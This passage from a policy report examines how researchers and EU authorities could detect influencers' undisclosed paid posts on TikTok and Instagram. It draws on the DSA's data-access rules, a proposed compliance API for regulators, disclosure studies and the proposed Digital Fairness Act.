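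The exercise is also conceptual. The team examined only TikTok and never sent a request, so nobody knows whether this kind of evidence would persuade a coordinator or the company. TikTok's user pages list information that it "may" collect, often as examples, so the company has some room to deny holding a particular item.

### An example request

Suppose a team wants to know how many Romanian influencers posted paid political videos without disclosing the payment in the month before the vote, and whether TikTok promoted those videos. The team needs to tie the project to a systemic risk, most obviously the DSA's category on elections. The argument that hidden advertising is illegal content is weaker here, because it rests on consumer law, which covers the promotion of products rather than presidential candidates.

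The team might ask for data on all public videos that Romanian accounts above a certain size posted between 25 October and 24 November 2024. Using the paper's findings on availability, its list could look like this:

| Data | Purpose | In the Research API? | Evidence that TikTok has it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captions, hashtags, transcripts | Find videos about the election | Yes | Privacy policy |
| Paid partnership tag | Separate declared from undeclared posts | No | Branded content policy |
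| Account type | Tell different kinds of accounts apart | No | Privacy policy |
| Moderation decisions | See whether TikTok acted on a video | No | Privacy policy |
| Audience demographics | See whom the videos reached | No | Privacy policy |
| Suggested search terms | See whether search promoted a candidate | No | Help pages |

The team itself can download the items in the first row and request the rest. To study promotion properly, it would also want records of how often TikTok recommended each video.

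These data would still not show which videos somebody had paid for. The team would need contracts, journalists' lists of participants, or a statistical model that recognises advertising. Earlier studies trained such models on posts with hashtags like #ad and then looked for similar posts without them. But those studies mostly dealt with commercial posts, and a video about the virtues of an unnamed president probably looks quite different from a product advertisement. Without outside evidence of payment, the team could only estimate how much of the advertising was hidden.

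Goanta and colleagues quote a clause that requires researchers to explain why they cannot do the project with existing data. The final delegated act has no such clause and is somewhat more lenient. If the data are available elsewhere, the coordinator checks whether the request is still justified, and the European Commission lists poor quality, unreliability and an unsuitable format as reasons it might be. The Commission's preliminary finding on TikTok's public data would help applicants argue that their request is justified.

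To support its request for the paid partnership tag, the team can point out that the API lacks it and that data donations would depend on the influencers the team suspects. It also has to address the public advertising archive, which the paper does not consider. Democracy Reporting International's *Skirting the Rules* describes how the organisation examined TikTok's archive during the election. Declared posts should appear there, so in principle a researcher could match videos against it. But a platform has to keep an entry for only one year after it last showed the ad, so a video that disappeared in 2024 may no longer be in the archive. The request for moderation decisions and suggested search terms is simpler to justify because neither the API nor data donations provide them.

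Finally, the data would reveal political opinions, which EU data protection law treats as sensitive. The team would need a legal basis for using the data and would have to describe the privacy risks. It should probably also offer to work in a secure environment.

### How much a request can cover

The example asks for every video from a group of accounts, and a coordinator might find that excessive. Under the DSA, the data must be "necessary for, and proportionate to" the research. Botero Arcila, Ramaciotti and Cabale argue for reading these words broadly in *Seeing in the dark* (2026). Researchers often need "system-level" data, meaning data on how a whole platform behaves rather than on a sample of its users. Their main example is political polarisation. Someone's position is extreme only in comparison with everyone else's, so a small or skewed sample can mislead. Keyword searches are also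 limited, because researchers must know in advance what to search for.

Hidden advertising fits this argument rather well, although Botero Arcila and colleagues do not discuss it. Undisclosed ads lack the hashtags that researchers would search for, and researchers also need the ordinary posts to work out what share of posts are hidden ads. But a complete set of posts from a defined group of influencers may be enough, and a request for that is easier to defend as proportionate than a request for a copy of the whole network.

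The delegated act offers some support for a broad reading. Its examples of data researchers may request include what individual users saw, how a platform personalises recommendations, and the results of tests on new features. If a platform has tested a more prominent disclosure button, a researcher could ask whether more creators used it. But Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access* tells applicants that the data must be "limited in scope".

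Botero Arcila and colleagues also want researchers to be able to revise their requests as they learn what data a platform has. This would ease the standoff more than any catalogue, since a team could start with an overview and then ask for specific fields. Under the present rules, according to Coimisiún na Meán, there is no express procedure for changing a request once the coordinator has sent it, unless the platform asks for a change. A team that discovers a better field halfway through may have to apply again and wait up to another 80 working days. Adding a team member also requires a new application.

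The final act kept the idea of inventories in the form of the data catalogue, so Botero Arcila and colleagues are too gloomy when they write that it dropped them. The published overviews of requests also go some way towards their proposed shared database. Goanta and colleagues also recommend clearer guidance on systemic risks, because national coordinators may interpret them differently, and a role for the Commission in bringing platforms, regulators and researchers together. The guidance would be especially useful for hidden advertising, where an applicant has to argue that the risk is systemic before anyone looks at the data.

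### Early experience with requests

The portal opened on 29 October 2025. In *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act*, Pierri, Araujo and colleagues (2025) expected the first decisions in late February 2026. Their account draws on an 18-month pilot with Commission officials and national coordinators, and on a meeting with large platforms. They expected the first requests to go slowly, partly because scientists, regulators and university data protection officers have different concerns.

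Goanta and colleagues feared that applications would overwhelm the coordinators in Ireland and the Netherlands, where most VLOPs have their EU base. The Irish coordinator, Coimisiún na Meán, seems to share this worry. It expects a high volume of applications and encourages researchers elsewhere in the EU to apply through their own national authority. This spreads some of the early work, but the Irish coordinator still makes the final decision.

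Platforms were reluctant to varying degrees in the meetings Pierri and colleagues describe. One suggestion was that researchers state their hypotheses and let the company test them. Pierri and colleagues distrust this, with some reason. They cite an independent analysis of a study by Meta and outside academics on the 2020 US election. The study made Meta's platforms look better at curbing misinformation than they normally were, because it did not disclose that Meta had temporarily changed its algorithms. Some other platforms hinted at legal action against researchers.

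A university with a small legal team is at a disadvantage in such a dispute. Even when there is no dispute, many researchers cannot afford the months an application takes without a grant, and they often need access to data before they can win one.

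## How authorities could monitor and enforce the rules

Researchers can measure hidden advertising, but only a public authority or a court can stop it. Goanta's 2022 Verfassungsblog essay suggests that authorities may struggle to do so because their powers overlap and are poorly coordinated. Illegal content under the DSA is anything that breaks EU or national law, so consumer, media and data protection authorities all have a stake in it, alongside the bodies that enforce the DSA. Under Article 40, the Commission and the Digital Services Coordinators can demand data from VLOPs to check compliance with the DSA. Under the Consumer Protection Cooperation Regulation, consumer authorities can already demand "any relevant documents, data or information" about an infringement. Goanta finds little in the DSA about how these bodies should work together, apart from a line in Article 57 that lets a coordinator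 involve other authorities "where appropriate". She fears that platforms will be able to exploit the lack of coordination if each authority develops its own data standards.

Consumer law is also awkward to enforce at scale because it targets the trader (here, the influencer or brand) rather than the platform. The Belgian economy ministry has asked influencers to publish their identity and address, as shops do. Authorities that work this way have to check creators one by one, and Goanta expects some authorities to monitor only the biggest creators. According to the news outlet Delano, Luxembourg's media regulator contacts influencers case by case and lacked the resources to compile national statistics.

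### A shared interface for regulators

In *The Case for a Legal Compliance API* (2022), Goanta and the computer scientists Bertaglia and Iamnitchi propose a single interface through which authorities could query a platform's data for signs of illegal conduct. They develop the idea through two scenarios about children. They wrote the paper before the DSA was final.

A French law of October 2020 covers child influencers under 16 who are the main subject of videos made for profit. Like child actors, they need permission from the authorities to do paid work. Platforms must encourage users to report videos that harm a child's dignity or integrity, and must help minors delete their personal data. When the paper appeared, no platform let families link a permit to the child's account. The authorities relied on complaints and small investigations to find out which children were working without a permit.

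In the second scenario, a child influencer hides advertising, or an influencer hides it from an audience of children. Consumer law already bans this for any audience, but children believe things more readily than adults and may feel they know the creator personally.

To automate any of this, somebody has to turn each legal question into a task for a computer. The paper's examples come to roughly this:

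| What the authority needs to know | How a computer could help | Data it would need |
|---|---|---|
| Is the creator or the audience under age? | Read stated birth dates, or estimate age | Posts, interactions, the platform's own age estimates |
| Is this a commercial account? | Check the account type, or infer it from posts | Trader records, account labels |
| Which creators work for the same company? | Map connections between accounts | Links between creators and brands |
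| Which country's law applies? | Read or estimate the location | Language, account description, IP address |
| Does the platform handle reports and deletions properly? | Retrieve and sort them | User reports, a "deleted by user" label |
| Is an unlabelled post an ad? | Predict it with a model | Post content, disclosure labels, a list of large accounts |

The information users give about themselves is often unreliable. Children lie about their age because platforms bar the youngest, and some creators avoid the "creator" account type because they suspect the platform will show their posts to fewer people. Most of these tasks therefore depend on inference, which platforms can do best because they have the most data.

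Every national authority with the legal power to investigate could use the proposed interface, including labour inspectors and consumer authorities. Authorities would also define what they can search for. This is the main difference from a research API, where the platform decides what to offer. In 2022, social media APIs could not list accounts by number of followers, so an authority could not use them to find the largest influencers in its country. Goanta and colleagues suggest that platforms could run the prediction models themselves, which would save authorities the computing costs.

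They do not trust platforms to hand over accurate data, and mention errors in data that Facebook had given to researchers. Consumer authorities already do "mystery shopping", in which they pose as ordinary customers. An authority could similarly retrieve data through a platform's other APIs without identifying itself, and compare the results. The law could also require the platform to prove that it complies. Authorities would need rules on how they handle the data, and people would need a remedy if an authority misused its powers.

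Goanta and colleagues hoped that the Commission would set technical standards for regulators' access in a delegated act. The delegated act on data access that the Commission adopted in 2025 covers researchers' access instead. A Digital Services Coordinator can ask for data through an API under Article 40, but the DSA does not require a shared interface for consumer, media and labour authorities. In EU law, the legal compliance API is still only a proposal as of late 2026.

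### Following one undisclosed post

In the earlier example, a cosmetics brand pays a creator by bank transfer to praise a face cream. Suppose she is Dutch, has slightly more than half a million Instagram followers, and does not mention the payment.

An influencer who hides that an Instagram post is paid for breaks the ban on concealed paid promotion, and so does the brand. Instagram becomes liable only if it learns that the post is illegal and leaves it up. The Dutch consumer authority could investigate, as could the Dutch Media Authority, which supervises video accounts with more than 500,000 followers. A viewer could also complain to the advertising industry's own committee, on which Goanta sits. The European Commission and the Irish coordinator enforce Instagram's duties under the DSA.

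With a legal compliance API, the consumer authority could ask for all recent posts about the brand that large Dutch accounts published without a disclosure label. Instagram's model would estimate how likely each post is to be an ad. A single post about a face cream may look like honest enthusiasm, but if thirty creators praise the same cream in the same week, the authority has good reason to suspect a campaign. Data on connections between accounts would probably be more useful than anything in the post itself.

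Instagram has no record of the bank transfer, so the authority would still have to ask the brand or the creator for their contract. An official would then have to decide whether the payment was for the promotion, whether viewers could tell anyway that it was an ad, and whether a warning is enough. Enforcement would not be automatic, but the API would give the authority a list of suspects for an ordinary investigation, which is much better than waiting for a complaint.

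### What large-scale checks have found

National authorities have already checked influencers by hand in a coordinated "sweep", whose results the European Commission published in February 2024. They examined the posts of 576 influencers and found that 558 (97%) posted commercial content, but only 112 of those, a fifth, systematically disclosed it. Of all 576, 38% did not use platform labels such as Instagram's "paid partnership". Many used vaguer words such as "collaboration" or just thanked the brand. Authorities judged that 451 influencers were running a commercial activity, but only 210 of these had registered as traders. That is 47% of the commercial group, or 36% of everyone checked, which is why accounts of the sweep give both percentages.

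The authorities marked 358 influencers for further investigation, and the Commission planned to consider what the results meant for platforms' duties under the DSA, according to SCL's *European Commission and consumer authorities investigate online influencers* (2024). The sweep is good evidence that inconsistent disclosure is common among the influencers it covered. But it counted influencers rather than posts, so it does not measure what share of posts are hidden ads. An influencer who forgot one label falls outside the 20% who disclose consistently, as does one who never discloses anything.

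Bertaglia, Goanta and colleagues (2024), in *Influencer Self-Disclosure Practices on Instagram*, measured the share of posts that influencers disclosed as advertising. They chose 100 influencers each from Brazil, Germany, the Netherlands and the United States, half with more than 500,000 followers and half with fewer, and collected 1,006,253 posts from 2010 to 2022. They counted a post as disclosed if it had the "paid partnership" label or a term such as "#ad" or its equivalent in another language. By this measure, 3.5% of posts were disclosed, somewhat more than the 2.5% that Duivenvoorde and Goanta had cited for what appears to be the same group of influencers.

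The team then removed the disclosure terms from the captions of disclosed ads, trained language models to recognise those captions, and ran the models on all the other posts.

| Country | Disclosed ads, share of posts | Suspected hidden ads, share of posts | Hidden share of all ads found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 2.2% | 12.3% | 85% |
| Germany | 16.4% | 4.6% | 22% |
| Netherlands | 1.2% | 15.4% | 93% |
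| United States | 1.9% | 13.4% | 88% |
| All | 3.5% | 12.3% | 78% |

Germany and the Netherlands apply the same EU directive, yet their results are almost opposite. Bertaglia and colleagues attribute this to the many German court cases on undisclosed advertising, whereas Dutch courts had not yet ruled on influencers. The explanation is plausible, but the study cannot prove it. Just 17% of the German accounts made 80% of the German disclosures. Some German courts had also said that influencers should label every post, and lawyers advised them to be cautious, so some of the labelled posts may not have been ads.

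The figures for hidden ads are rough. To test the American model, fifteen master's students read 1,210 captions in groups of three, and a post counted as an ad if most of its group considered it one. The model found 151 (67%) of the 224 hidden ads the students had identified. Nobody tested the models for the other three countries on hidden ads. The students considered about 37% of the unlabelled posts in their sample to be ads, whereas the model flagged only about 14% of all unlabelled American posts. Missed ads explain only part of that gap. The students did not know who had been paid, and the model had no payment data either.

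The same study includes a simpler check that doesn't use a model. The team listed 1,490 brands that had appeared both in a "paid partnership" label and in the caption of the same post. Influencers tagged these brands in 51,600 posts and disclosed only a quarter of them. An authority could start its search with the undisclosed posts, though they are not necessarily ads, since people also tag brands they like.

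The study also found that disclosed ads averaged slightly more likes and comments (56,300) than suspected hidden ads (52,000). This undermines one reason influencers hide ads, which is the fear that a label will reduce engagement. Both kinds of ad did worse overall than ordinary posts. A few very popular accounts drive these averages, so they do not show what would happen if a particular influencer started to disclose.

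The study used data from CrowdTangle, a tool that Meta offered voluntarily and closed in August 2024. Nobody can now repeat the study in the same way, which supports Goanta's case for an interface that platforms cannot withdraw.

### Objections to automated monitoring

Goanta and colleagues acknowledge that an interface that lets many authorities search accounts by age, location and connections could be misused for surveillance, but their safeguards are the vaguest part of the design. The risk differs a good deal between the two scenarios. A search for hidden advertising can be limited to large commercial accounts, whose owners have chosen to run a public business. To find children whom nobody has declared, a platform would have to estimate the age of everyone who appears to be an influencer, and probably of many others. An API that began with searches for hidden advertising would be easier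 to defend.

In the American test, the students judged that one in five of the posts the model classed as ads was not an ad. If the same rate applied to all 123,600 suspected hidden ads in the study, about 25,000 would be false alarms. The true number could be higher, because the test sample contained a much larger share of ads than the full dataset. This error rate is tolerable if an official reviews each case before anyone contacts the creator, but it rules out automatic fines.

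**General monitoring.** Goanta mentions the DSA's ban on general monitoring duties but does not explain how the API would comply with it. If an authority asks for labels, reports or age estimates that the platform already has, the conflict seems small. Requiring the platform to run a new model over every post to look for hidden ads would be much harder to justify. An authority could avoid the problem by running its own model on a limited set of accounts, but then it would have to pay for the computing.

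Platforms already struggle to detect organised manipulation, and Goanta and colleagues admit that it is hard to ask them to search for networks of lawbreakers too. Consumer authorities have little experience with digital evidence. If an authority can see every breach, it also has to choose openly which ones to ignore. The paper compares hidden advertising to the Dutch ban on most fireworks at the end of 2021, which so many people ignored that the police could pursue only a few of them.

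Goanta replies in the Verfassungsblog essay that there is "no other alternative to digital monitoring", because platforms are so far ahead in technology and scale. This is convincing if the aim is to find a large share of hidden ads. Court cases could be another way to get more influencers to disclose, since her research with Bertaglia found that German influencers began to label their posts after such cases, without any such interface. The two approaches would work well together, because courts can only rule on the cases that someone brings.

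Consumer authorities have successfully used digital monitoring to check advertised discounts. EU law requires a shop that advertises a discount to state the product's lowest price in the previous 30 days. Before Black Friday in 2022, authorities in 13 countries used an AI tool from the European Commission to track the prices of 16,000 products on 176 websites. About a quarter of the advertised discounts broke the rules. The tool could detect these breaches by comparing the prices that shops publish. Hidden ads are harder to detect because nobody publishes the payments behind them.

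### The fine on X and the Digital Fairness Act

The Commission has so far used the DSA mainly for problems other than hidden advertising. Jóźwiak (2025) reports in *Waiting for the DSA's Big Enforcement Moment* that by late November 2025 the Commission had opened 14 proceedings and sent more than 70 requests for information, but had not yet found any platform in breach. Its only preliminary findings on systemic risk concerned illegal products on AliExpress and Temu. Jóźwiak calls consumer protection "low-hanging" fruit because detailed EU laws already spell out what it requires, which they don't do for a right such as human dignity. By that logic, hidden advertising should be a fairly easy case too.

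On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million in its first decision that a platform had broken the DSA. It objected to X's paid "verified" checkmarks, which misled users about who was behind an account, to problems with X's advertising archive, and to the obstacles X had created for researchers seeking public data. Fixing the archive and removing those obstacles would help research on hidden advertising, but the decision did not cover undisclosed brand deals or X's lack of a button for declaring them.

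Consumer law may offer a more direct answer. The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), proposed on 11 November 2026, would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. Parliament and the Council have yet to take positions, and the rules would apply only 12 months after entering into force.

The proposal defines influencer marketing and gives it its own article, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). Goanta had pointed out in 2021 that the term lacked a legal definition. Under Article 11, influencers would have to label each commercial post "advertisement" or "commercial collaboration", using the DSA's disclosure function when they post on platforms. Brands would have to make sure, by contract or otherwise, that the influencers they hire comply.

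This would close a gap in the rules, which require platforms to offer a disclosure tool but let creators ignore it. The change would be large. Among the disclosed posts that Bertaglia and colleagues found, only 31% in Brazil, 27% in the Netherlands, 10% in the United States and 3% in Germany relied on Instagram's own label. Most of the rest used hashtags or words in the caption, which would no longer be enough in the EU. Software can easily find a post that says "#ad" but lacks the platform's label, though it would have no such clue when a creator discloses nothing.

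A revised Consumer Protection Cooperation Regulation, which the Commission proposed at the same time, would also let it investigate widespread infringements itself and fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide turnover. These powers might suit a case against a brand that runs the same hidden campaign across Europe, but national authorities would still handle the case of the Dutch creator with her face cream. In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) think a regulation may reduce differences in interpretation between countries and make cross-border enforcement easier. A regulation would not by itself give Dutch authorities more staff or bring more cases before Dutch courts.

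Article 11 places its duties on influencers and the businesses that hire them. For ordinary deals made by email, consumer law would therefore still leave out the platform, as Goanta complained in 2022. Authorities would still need the platform's data to find creators who don't disclose these deals.
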